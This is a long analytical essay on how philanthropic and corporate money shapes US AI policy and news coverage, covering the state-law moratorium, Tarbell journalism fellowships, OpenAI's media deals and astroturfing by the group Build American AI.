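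A researcher could measure crowding out properly by counting hearings and bills on AI discrimination before and after catastrophic risk became prominent, then doing the same for a similar issue, such as online privacy. A fall for AI discrimination but not for the similar issue would support the critics. The rise of ChatGPT would complicate the comparison because it increased interest in nearly every AI issue.

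### Critics inside the movement

Some people who share the funders' fears think the money went to the wrong kind of work. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has argued that institutions linked to effective altruism would not support public campaigns for a pause because they wanted to keep their influence with AI companies. Green-Lowe, whose Center for AI Policy lost most of its staff for lack of money, argued that funders had paid for too much research and too little advocacy. Both claims call for caution, because both critics ran groups that would have gained if funders had changed their priorities. But the grants to CSET, RAND and Horizon do fit their description, since they paid for experts and officials and hardly any of the money went to persuading voters.

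Other members of the movement have complained that Open Philanthropy's grantees avoid conservatives for fear of losing their funding. Horizon's record is evidence against this, because it placed more fellows with Republicans in Congress than with Democrats and sent others to the Heritage Foundation. Horizon may be an exception, though, because a programme that takes no positions can work with conservatives more easily than a group that makes policy demands.

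Open Philanthropy had some reason to prefer quiet work. Few voters had heard of the danger in 2021, and a public campaign might have made the funder look eccentric to the officials CSET was trying to reach. Some politicians still react that way. The senior Democrat who wanted a special committee to study AI also told Solender that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their credibility.

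Relying on experts from a small movement created a different weakness. In September 2026 officials in the Trump administration attacked effective altruism by name, and the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Nolan and Forlini (2026) suggest in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that opponents of regulation hoped to discredit wider fears about AI by tying them to an unpopular group. A broad public campaign would have been harder to discredit this way. The attacks don't seem to have reassured many people, since 63 percent of Americans in a recent Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

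The weeks after Coxon's resignation tested both strategies. Within days, public alarm had brought Cruz, who had attacked RAND two years before, to negotiate a safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected the bill as early as the following week, and The News International described Cruz as a co-sponsor. But by 29 September the talks had stalled. According to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Cruz said that the parties still didn't agree on the text and that no committee could vote on it before the election.

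## How do companies and their allies argue against new AI rules?

Senator Cruz had a record of opposing AI rules before those talks. In 2025 he championed a proposal to stop American states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, which OpenAI and Google also supported. Companies usually argue that a particular rule is premature, costs too much or comes from the wrong level of government. They seldom claim that AI should have no rules. Think tanks often make the same arguments.

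### Counting arguments in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, list 27 "mechanisms" by which companies can bend AI regulation towards their own interests.

| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political donations |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials who take jobs at companies they used to oversee |
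| Market influence | 4 | Enlisting small firms to oppose a policy |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Ignoring or misreading existing laws, punishing whistleblowers |
| Influence on knowledge and debate | 10 | Funding research, exaggerating what AI can do, playing down its harms |

Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news stories and draft the list. The researchers tested the draft on 25 articles, picked at random from 100 that colleagues had shared in a private forum. They then applied it to 75 Reuters articles from around the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. To find these, they searched Google News, kept Reuters stories whose headlines contained words such as "Nvidia", "CEO", "antitrust" or "policy", and sampled from the 181 that looked relevant.

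Two researchers read each article separately and marked the mechanisms it described. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any mechanism they couldn't agree on. For example, one researcher had marked a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of a government, but the pair decided that coercion needed an explicit threat. The discussion corrected mistakes, but because the two agreed so little at the start, another team could reach quite different totals from the same articles.

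The final count was 249 instances, and only 11 articles had none. In 49 articles, the researchers also found an argument that they believed served to justify capture. "Regulation stifles innovation" appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15. Appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about losing an AI race, came next, followed by arguments about competitiveness in 12. Only seven articles contained the complaint that rules are unclear or inconsistent, the closest match to the American argument about a patchwork of state laws. But the sample ends in March 2025, two months before Congress took up the moratorium on those laws.

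How the researchers chose articles greatly affected what they found. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles, because colleagues had shared the forum articles as examples of influence over regulation. The Reuters sample is a better guide, though it comes from months when companies had the most reason to lobby, and the headline filter favoured stories about large companies. The University of Edinburgh press summary, *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, hides this difference by describing all 100 articles as coming from around the four events.

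The labels also assume bad faith, which is a more basic problem. If a company warns that a rule will slow innovation, the study counts the warning as a narrative that rationalises capture, even if it is correct. The study also doesn't measure how often safety groups, unions or charities use the same methods, though several of its definitions would fit them. RAND's drafts for Biden's executive order, for example, look like "direct involvement in rulemaking", which covers any outside body that helps to develop policy without a legal mandate. Companies probably do more of this than charities, since they hire most of the lobbyists, but the study can't show that.

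Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether any mechanism changed a regulation. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as "an emergency", which is more than a catalogue of news stories can support. The average number of mechanisms per article rose from about two to about three by early 2025, but this may be because companies became more aggressive or because Reuters wrote about them differently. The lead researcher's laboratory has grants from the MacArthur Foundation and the European AI & Society Fund, which both support work on present harms. The paper discloses the grants, and the funders probably chose researchers who already distrusted large AI companies.

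### What policy experts saw in 2024

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, uses a stricter definition of capture, which requires that industry influence lead to a policy that harms the public interest. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with experts from Congress, universities, think tanks and a foundation, including a few in Europe. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts didn't think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried that they might.

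In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13, and influence over academics in 10. The interviewer had shown them a table of possible channels, so these numbers partly reflect which items they recognised. Experts described companies telling officials that regulation would mean losing an arms race with China, or that safety and innovation were opposites. A former congressional staffer said that companies liked to argue in the "technical weeds", where officials were at a disadvantage. Most experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed whether companies might use regulation to affect competition.

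These interviews are now mainly useful as history. Only four experts considered donations and gifts an important channel, but the industry had not yet begun to finance super PACs such as Leading the Future. The interviews also predate the fight over California's SB 1047 and the attempt to block state laws.

The same former staffer said that companies can back people whose sincere "ideological commitments" already suit them, instead of paying anyone to change their mind. This is a selection effect, and it may apply to the paper too. RAND paid for the research with gifts from supporters not named in the paper. Open Philanthropy, which had an interest in warnings about weak regulation, was a large donor to RAND's AI work at the time.

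### When safety research becomes a reason to wait

Companies can also use safety work to argue against binding rules, according to *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025). The paper builds on legal scholar Tim Wu's idea that technology can help a company avoid an existing law or obtain a more favourable one. A messaging service that encrypts messages so that even it can't read them has little to hand over when a regulator asks. A company that trains its models on synthetic data, generated by other AI systems, may argue that privacy and copyright laws don't apply.

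Yew and Judge's most interesting example concerns evaluations, the tests companies use to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities. In 2023 OpenAI told the US government that the science of these tests was "nascent" and that officials should help it mature. Anthropic, in a 2024 letter on SB 1047, called the same immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yet both companies' voluntary safety frameworks depend on such tests. Yew and Judge describe a loop in which companies present the tests as rigorous enough for the public to trust their promises, but too immature for a law.

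The two positions are easier to reconcile than Yew and Judge suggest. A company that acts on a rough test risks delaying a product for no reason, while a government that uses one to impose fines may punish companies that did nothing wrong. But a company that makes this argument sincerely should be able to say what would make a test mature enough, or it can repeat the argument forever. Casper and colleagues object similarly to the article that urged a high standard of evidence for AI rules, saying its milestones for researchers were so vague that nobody could tell when they had been met. They also quote Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wanted no new kind of regulation until researchers understood the "marginal risks" of AI, meaning the dangers it adds to those of existing computer systems.

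AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* contrasts companies' voluntary agreements with their response to SB 1047, a bill that would have required documentation and review. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let a government institute test their models, while much of the industry fought the bill. The criticism is fair to OpenAI but less fair to Anthropic, which eventually gave the bill cautious support.

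Yew and Judge do not claim that the technologies fail. Encryption, for example, does protect users, even if it also spares a company some legal trouble. Yew and Judge also do not show that companies adopted these methods to weaken regulation. Both have ties to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, so their criticism comes from within the AI safety field.

### From a think-tank paper to a bill

The argument about a patchwork of state laws is easier to trace than most because one person publicly promoted it at nearly every stage. States had begun to pass AI laws while Congress passed almost none. Colorado's May 2024 law, for example, requires risk assessments for AI used in areas such as jobs, housing and healthcare, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.

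In June 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute recommended that Congress's Joint Economic Committee support a "learning period moratorium," a pause on new AI rules (Thierer 2024). The institute's *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium* took as a model the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which limited taxes on internet access and online trade. It also cited a 2004 law that held back federal rules on commercial human spaceflight.

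R Street doesn't have to name its donors. Google included it in a 2023 fund for think tanks, and Thierer had served on an AI commission set up by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. These ties gave companies a reason to welcome the paper, but there is no evidence that any of them asked for it.

The idea didn't catch on at once. A bipartisan House task force published a long report on AI in December 2024. In the podcast *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI’s Report* (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, 2024), Thierer's main complaint was that the report paid too little attention to the patchwork.

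In early 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked for comments on privacy law and included a question about state AI laws. Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, replied that legislators had introduced more than 900 AI bills in three months, compared with 743 in all of 2024. He quoted and credited an essay in which Andreessen Horowitz argued that large companies could cope with different state laws but "[s]tartups don't have these luxuries". The firm invests in AI start-ups and had promised in 2023 to fund candidates who shared its views on technology.

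He also quoted the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, who had warned nine days earlier against regulating as Europe and California do. Guthrie therefore didn't need persuading. The comment gave a sympathetic legislator figures, quotations and a mechanism to consider, much as Hall and Deardorff's model predicts.

In May the committee released a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing "any law or regulation" that regulated AI. Thierer told a reporter that he had written none of it, according to R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. The differences between his proposal and the bill support his account.

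| Version | Rules it would block | Duration | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street, 2024 | Certain new federal, state and local AI rules | A limited period | Ban on making new rules |
| House bill, May 2025 | Existing and new state and local AI laws | Ten years | Ban on enforcement |
| Senate committee, June 2025 | State and local AI laws | Ten years | Condition on broadband funding |
| Executive order, December 2025 | State laws the administration considers too burdensome | No fixed end | Lawsuits and the threat of lost broadband funding |

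The House bill would have restricted states more than Thierer proposed, since it would have suspended laws already in force. But it would have restricted Congress and federal agencies less than he had wanted.

Other groups repeated Thierer's argument and cited him by name. Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules* quoted the bill and referred readers to his articles. International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* also warned of a costly patchwork and recommended a period of "regulatory forbearance". A press story that R Street posted on its site, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, credited Thierer too. The dates support that credit, though R Street has good reason to publicize it.

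The number of state AI bills also became a talking point. It had exceeded 1,000 by the time of the House vote, and Thierer, in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, warned of "the Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks". Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* instead cited nearly 700 state bills in 2024 as evidence that states were responding to consumers' worries while Congress did nothing. The count can't settle the matter, because it includes bills that never pass, which companies don't have to comply with.

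Brookings, like R Street, had been named in Google's fund, but it published the case against the moratorium, which Google supported. It seems more likely that Google gave to institutes that already held a range of views than that its money changed what they said.

### How good is the argument?

Software crosses state borders, so a law in one large state can change a product for everyone. California legislators may in effect decide what Texans can use, though no Texan voted for them. AEI argues that the Constitution gives Congress the power to deal with this kind of problem. Some support for this argument came from people with no obvious financial motive. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, warned about a patchwork of state laws even as he signed his state's AI law, and he later endorsed a moratorium. Colorado's legislators then postponed the law because of its cost and confusing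 provisions, according to Thierer's testimony to the hearing "AI at a Crossroads".

The cost of a patchwork of state laws depends on whether the laws conflict or merely overlap. Suppose ten states pass AI laws. If each makes different demands and costs a start-up $50,000 a year, the total is $500,000. But if the strictest law costs $80,000 and obeying it also satisfies the other nine, the start-up might pay only $5,000 more per law for a lawyer to check the rest, or $125,000 in all. A national law as strict as the strictest state's would save the start-up $450,000 in the first case and $45,000 in the second. Promoters of the moratorium mostly counted bills, which doesn't show which case is closer to reality. In September 2025, though, Thierer cited an essay on what AI legislation might cost by Will Rinehart, who has also written for AEI.

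Kak and Myers-West, who lead the AI Now Institute, replied that the complaint about a patchwork was "not grounded in fact", since states were passing targeted rules that were easy to administer. That goes too far, given that Colorado reconsidered its own law. Their objection to the breadth of the proposal was stronger. The Washington Post opinion article *A dangerous plan to win the AI race is circulating* pointed out that the bill covered existing laws as well as new ones, at a time when the federal government had failed to act. Thierer answered that states could still pass rules that applied to every technology equally. For example, a state could have kept banning discrimination in hiring, but it would have had trouble requiring an audit of hiring software.

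In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) makes a more ambitious case for relying on general laws. He argues that the law of fraud, contracts and negligence already covers most of the harm new technologies do, and that special rules soon go out of date because legislators can't predict how a technology will develop. He also uses Olson's theory to argue that large technology companies, as the best-organised interest, will shape whatever rules Congress writes. But the same companies may prefer no rules, as OpenAI and Google apparently did in 2025. Courts also usually act after somebody has been hurt and can prove it, which works poorly for an applicant who never learns that software rejected them and doesn't work at all for a catastrophe.

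Critics also doubted that Congress would use the moratorium to write a national law. In *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a New York state senator replied to Thierer and his co-author Kevin Frazier that a strong federal law was "unlikely". AEI predicted the opposite, arguing that Congress could use the states' activity as an excuse to do nothing and that a moratorium would remove the excuse.

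AEI's prediction doesn't account for companies' incentives. While states are passing laws, companies have a reason to ask Congress for a single national one. A moratorium would give them uniformity without a national law, and they could then lobby against any federal bill. Thierer's model, the Internet Tax Freedom Act, was temporary until Congress made it permanent in 2016. A permanent limit on internet taxes may be good policy, but the example gives little reason to expect that a temporary pause will end on time.

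The patchwork argument often came with an appeal to competition with China. In June 2025, *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade* (Bellan and Zeff, 2025) named OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Marc Andreessen among those who combined the two. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) rejects the idea that a country becomes safer by giving up safety rules to win a race, and argues that such a race puts everyone in danger. Both sides tend to treat all regulation as alike. The United States could lose its lead if every release faced a long delay, but a law on tenant-screening software seems unlikely to help China.

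### A 99 to 1 defeat and an executive order

Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions that don't affect the budget. The House attached the moratorium to an upgrade of the Commerce Department's computers and passed the bill in May. Cruz's committee instead linked it to broadband funding. Thierer, who had earlier proposed the policy, thought this would make it "more palatable under the Byrd rule", as quoted in R Street Institute's *US Senate committee pitches AI law moratorium linked to state broadband funding*. He and Frazier also published a guide to the bill, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*.

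Members of both parties opposed the moratorium on state-level regulation of AI. Seventeen Republican governors signed a letter against it, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025). Senators tried to save it by shortening it to five years, but the compromise collapsed, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

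The vote was a clear defeat for some of the richest companies in the world, but it exaggerates how many senators disliked the idea. Cruz was one of the 99. Once the compromise had failed, supporters gained nothing by voting for the proposal. Cruz later called it "not at all dead", as MLex's *State AI law moratorium proposal ‘not at all dead’* reported.

In November a House Republican leader suggested adding a similar measure to the annual defence bill, and a draft executive order leaked. Objections, including some from Republican state leaders, delayed the order for a few weeks, but President Trump signed it on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome, a method similar to that of Cruz's Senate version.

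A president can't repeal a state law by order, so Birhane and colleagues overstate the order's effect when they describe it as "banning state-level AI regulations". States could keep enforcing their laws unless a court stopped them, though a small state might give way to avoid a lawsuit. Schneier on Security attributes the renewed campaign to "conservative ideology, cash, and China". All three were present, but we can't tell from that whether the order would have been issued without the cash. David Sacks, the White House adviser who pushed for the order, was a technology investor, so even his motives would be hard to separate.

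By September 2026 OpenAI and Cruz had both moved towards a national safety law, though the Senate talks on one had stalled. Companies can still use the patchwork argument, because it supports either one federal law or none. Its effect now depends on what the federal law would require. A strict national law would meet the critics' main objection to preemption, while a weak one that overrode the states would achieve much of what the moratorium was meant to do.

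### Did the belief come before the money?

Defenders of market-oriented institutes reply that they held these views long before AI companies had money to give. The record largely supports them. Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation*, which argues that people should generally be free to try new technologies without approval, came out in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. In March 2024 testimony, Thierer (2024) traced the approach to the Clinton administration's 1997 policy of letting the internet be "born free". Two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had no reason to favour Thierer, and they also traced the industry's arguments to the libertarian technology politics of the 1990s.

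This is good evidence against steering by AI companies, but weaker evidence that business money played no part, because technology companies and wealthy libertarians were supporting such institutes well before the AI boom. Thierer wrote the book at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that Charles Koch has long funded. Google, itself an AI company, is also one of these older donors.

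Frazier's case counts against the simple view that philanthropists worried about AI steer the people they fund. In December 2024 he was a Tarbell fellow, on a programme such philanthropists help to fund. Six months later he was explaining the moratorium alongside Thierer, in terms its critics considered far too favourable.

But funding can still be the reason a sincere belief spreads. Yudkowsky and Bostrom held their views on catastrophic AI risk before Open Philanthropy paid anyone to work on them, but that doesn't show that the grants had no effect. The same standard should apply to Thierer, whose mind companies didn't need to change. They needed someone with a ready proposal and a salary, and legislators who would listen to him.

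The moratorium went from a think-tank paper to a bill that passed the House in about a year. Most think-tank proposals never get that far, so its quick rise suggests that corporate support may have helped. The Republican victory in the 2024 election is another plausible reason, since it gave the moratorium's supporters control of both houses of Congress. To separate the two effects, a researcher could compare the moratorium with R Street's proposals on subjects such as criminal justice, where no rich industry stood to gain. If Republicans took up those proposals just as quickly, the election would explain most of the moratorium's progress.

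## How does money reach news coverage and public debate about AI?

Thierer made the case for a moratorium in testimony, letters to committees and think-tank papers, which few voters read. Most people learn about AI from reporters and from personalities on YouTube and TikTok, and donors and companies now pay both. These funders' control over what the audience hears ranges from very little, when they pay a newspaper reporter's salary, to almost complete, when they buy an advertisement.

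### Reporters on a philanthropist's salary

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that Cillian Crosson founded in 2022, pays journalists to cover AI at established news organisations. In a 2025 appeal for donations, it describes a twelve-month fellowship with a stipend of up to $70,000 and nine months in a newsroom such as Bloomberg, The Guardian or Time. The fellowship program had 7 fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Tarbell also pays for individual reporting projects and publishes Transformer, which covers AI for people in government and industry.

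Coefficient Giving is Tarbell's largest donor. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have each given between $100,000 and $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists less predictable donors, such as the family foundation of the economist Robert Shiller. Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good* records a $999,000 grant from Open Philanthropy for the fellowship and for a charity that Crosson co-founded. Open Philanthropy categorized the grant as building the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, so it evidently wanted the money to do more than improve technology journalism.

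Under Tarbell's rules, the host newsroom controls the journalism. "Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments, or angles," Crosson told Tani for *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (2025). People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge's parent company confirmed that those organizations' own editors supervise the fellows.

The rules don't cover who becomes a fellow. Tarbell says it judges applicants on their journalism and their understanding of AI, not on ideology. But Tarbell Center's *Tarbell Fellowship 2025* described ideal applicants as "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence", so the advertisement itself selected for people with that concern. Tarbell Center's *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* dropped a line that recommended journalism to people who want to reduce AI risk, though Tarbell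 still hoped that journalists would "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". The selection is loose, however, since Tarbell accepted Frazier, Thierer's co-author.

### The Washington Examiner's charges

In 2025 the Washington Examiner accused a network of donors of paying to "insert reporters in major newsrooms". It reviewed articles by that year's Tarbell fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. It didn't compare them with articles by other AI reporters, who presumably often cover those topics too. Many of the stories it listed were about deepfakes, cheating, biased models or data centres' energy use. These topics have more to do with AI's present harms than with the catastrophic risks that most of Tarbell's donors care about.

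The Examiner's point about resources was stronger. NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after taking on a fellow whose salary it didn't pay. Tarbell's money is an information subsidy because it makes reporting on AI cheaper for an editor than reporting on other subjects.

That fellow wrote a story about OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits that had criticised it. One of the groups in the story was the Future of Life Institute, which helps fund Tarbell. After OpenAI complained privately to NBC, the network added a disclosure, which readers should have had from the start. But according to Tani, OpenAI objected to who had paid for the story, not the reporting, so the complaint gives no reason to doubt the facts.

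Crosson replied that OpenAI was trying to discredit independent reporting instead of answering it. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director, said the funder had no involvement in coverage decisions. Bajekal used to be executive editor of Time, which has hosted four fellows. Tani thought the fellows had produced real scoops, some critical of Anthropic, but advised editors to think twice about reporters whose salaries come from an organisation with a point of view. Semafor, Tani's employer, had briefly taken a fellow but ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

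The Examiner also criticised The Argument, a centre-left publication that received $1 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2025 for journalism on "abundance, progress, and economic growth". The Examiner pointed out that The Argument had since published a call for a right to sue AI companies, an article about ChatGPT and "the end of learning", and a favourable review of a book that warns of human extinction. The Examiner's article includes no reply from The Argument. Three pieces selected from a publication's whole output are weak evidence of the funder's influence. A grant for journalism about economic growth would also be an odd way to promote alarm about AI, although any editor would know the funder's other interests.

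In September 2026, the month Coxon resigned, Crozier (2026) made the broader charge in the same newspaper, in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, that Anthropic's allies back the organisations warning about AI. Money from Moskovitz and Tallinn, both early investors in Anthropic, does support Tarbell. But both were funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, so they didn't need shares in the company to want this kind of journalism. When a reporter asked about the investments for a Philadelphia Inquirer article in April 2026, Coefficient Giving declined to comment and Tallinn did not respond.

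### What OpenAI gives newsrooms

OpenAI also supports journalism through the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit local news. In July 2026 OpenAI renewed its deal with the group, promising $5 million in cash and $3 million in technology credits over two years. According to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, the original 2023 deal provided $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits, and led to grants for 31 news organisations. If all the cash went to these organisations, they received about $161,000 each on average.

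The newsrooms used the support to build tools for fundraising, translation and data analysis. The support doesn't pay anyone to write about OpenAI, so it is unlikely to influence particular stories. But an editor who relies on the tools could become slower to see AI as a threat, or more reluctant to annoy OpenAI. Tom Rubin, who oversees intellectual property and content at OpenAI, told Axios that the partnerships show that the technology "can benefit society". The partnerships may also improve OpenAI's standing with publishers while the New York Times and other newspapers sue it for copyright infringement.

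Much of the press that covers these arrangements also takes part in them. OpenAI has helped pay for Axios to open in several cities, as Axios disclosed at the end of its story. OpenAI also funds a programme at the Lenfest Institute for Journalism that gives grants to publishers including The Philadelphia Inquirer.

In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily online talk show about technology with a small but influential audience. Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) reported a price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. Even $100 million would be 20 times the cash in the local-news renewal. Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, said that the contract protects the show's editorial independence. He also said that the show will be more effective if people recognise it as independent, which matches Gandy's view of information subsidies.

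### Counting the experts whom reporters quote

Think tanks and advocacy groups also reach the news by supplying people to quote. A New York Post article on AI "doomerism", excerpted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, quoted Nathan Leamer, who directs the advocacy group Build American AI. It also repeated a claim by another group, the Bull Moose Project, that a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion. That is more than ten times what Coefficient Giving reports committing to AI safety, security and recruitment in 2024 and 2025 combined, so the total probably includes much spending on other causes.

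Researchers can measure how often reporters rely on experts with a particular kind of funding. Freeman (2023) did this in *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, a study for the Quincy Institute, which favours military restraint. Freeman searched annual reports and press investigations for the donors of 33 highly ranked American foreign policy think tanks, then emailed the remaining think tanks to ask. Of the 27 whose donors Freeman could identify, 21 had money from the Defense Department or one of its 100 largest contractors. In news articles about American arms and the war in Ukraine, think tanks with defence-industry money received 85 percent of the mentions, seven times as many as those without it.

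These results are less striking than they sound. If the count covered the same 27 think tanks and reporters had chosen among them at random, the 21 with defence money would have received 78 percent of the mentions. The seven-to-one ratio in mentions would then be only two to one per institute. The ten highest-ranked institutes all had defence money, but reporters would probably call Brookings more often than a smaller institute regardless of funding. Freeman also counted any amount of defence money, so the Center for American Progress qualified because of funding from Microsoft, which sells to the Pentagon.

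Freeman found a correlation between defence funding and support for sending arms, but did not claim that the money caused the support. The direction of influence is unclear in the case of the Heritage Foundation, which had been one of the largest recipients of defence-industry money before it decided to refuse it. Its president declared a readiness to confront "well-connected defense contractors". The money may have restrained Heritage until then, or Heritage's politics may have changed first and made the money unwelcome.

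The closest equivalent for AI is an older, simpler study from 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Researchers at Oxford's Reuters Institute found that about a third of the sources in British news articles on AI came from industry, nearly twice the share from universities. They sorted people by employer, not by who funded the employer. No more recent count like Freeman's is widely known for AI. Such a count would have to allow for mixed funding, since AEI, for example, has money from both OpenAI and MacArthur. It would also need to show how often reporters quoted each institute before it received the money.

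### Paid videos and invented people

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, some donors who fear an AI catastrophe have shifted their attention from officials to online video. ControlAI's own YouTube videos from 2025 and early 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration had 1.6 million and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored had 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month.

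Sponsored creators don't always agree with their sponsors. Hank Green, whose show ControlAI sponsored, leans towards the view that "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

On the other side of the debate is Build American AI, a social-welfare group linked to Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by technology executives and investors. In 2025 the two groups ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws. Build American AI also hired a marketing agency that offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the agency approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, and Lorenz wrote about the offer for WIRED.

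Some of the group's contractors posted online as invented people. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Build American AI admitted an outside vendor was behind several anonymous accounts on X. Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, of the watchdog the Midas Project, had linked the group to two accounts. One mocked people who fear AI, and the other, "John Doomer", pretended to be one of them and posted a picture of an assault rifle. Posts like that could make real critics of AI look dangerous.

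*The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (Johnston, 2026) investigates a website called Acutus, whose "reporter" had emailed a critic of the AI industry for comment. Detection software flagged 97 percent of the site's 94 articles as wholly or partly AI-generated. About 15 percent of the articles covered AI, including attacks on Anthropic and on states that regulate AI. Johnston connected the site to the super PAC Leading the Future through a public relations firm whose president had promoted Acutus. One of the firm's clients is Targeted Victory, a consultancy whose chief executive co-founded the super PAC.

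Futurism called this evidence "not a smoking gun". Leading the Future said that a vendor appeared to have used the platform without its knowledge, and that it had dismissed the vendor. This statement makes a connection likely but doesn't show that the super PAC ordered the articles. Few people seem to have read them, since Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to the site. However, the site's operators used its code to welcome programs that collect text for AI models, so they may have hoped that chatbots would repeat its claims.

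### Who funds Build American AI?

As a social-welfare group, Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors. The people involved gave Transformer conflicting accounts.

| Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|
| Nathan Leamer, the group's director, on 3 May 2026 | Four entities fund the project, and "OpenAI is just one of them" |
| Leamer, later | The "corporate funders all have a say", but deal directly with the super PAC's two leaders |
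| OpenAI | Neither the company nor its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have donated to the group or taken part in it |
| Leading the Future | Neither it nor any affiliate has ever received money from OpenAI, and its two leaders make all the decisions |

OpenAI's denial could be accurate if Leamer wrote "OpenAI" as shorthand for the Brockmans, who gave $25 million to Leading the Future, the super PAC that Leamer said funds Build American AI. But "corporate funders" is an odd description of a married couple, and the claim that these funders have a say contradicts what Leading the Future has said. Super PACs must report what they pay out, so any transfer to Build American AI should be public. A company could give to Build American AI directly without appearing in those records.

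OpenAI says that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity and that Lehane, who advised on setting up the super PAC Leading the Future, no longer has a role in it. But according to Obsolete, AI policy strategist Dave Kasten wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" when describing what the super PAC wants.

Transformer also has an interest in this dispute, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supports the movement that Leading the Future campaigns against. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* discloses the funding, and Transformer says it is editorially independent of its funders. The funding matters little in this case, because Leamer made the statements in text messages and neither denial disputed that the messages were real. It is a better reason to ask which stories Transformer doesn't cover.

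### More coverage or different coverage?

Donors' money has probably increased the amount of reporting on AI. The Tarbell Center estimates that only a few dozen journalists cover AI full-time. If there were 40 without its help, 16 fellows would add 40 percent. Tarbell also reports that 42 percent of its full-time alumni have moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets, so part of the effect outlasts the grants. The increase may be smaller, since some fellows would have found such work anyway, and an editor who gets a fellow for free can move a salaried reporter from AI to another subject.

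There is much less evidence that the money changes the content of coverage, and the clearest examples come from online video. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, recruited creators who had made videos about subjects such as romance novels and climate change. It required them to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society, from lost jobs to catastrophe. This steered at least their choice of subject, while Build American AI's agency also specified the message.

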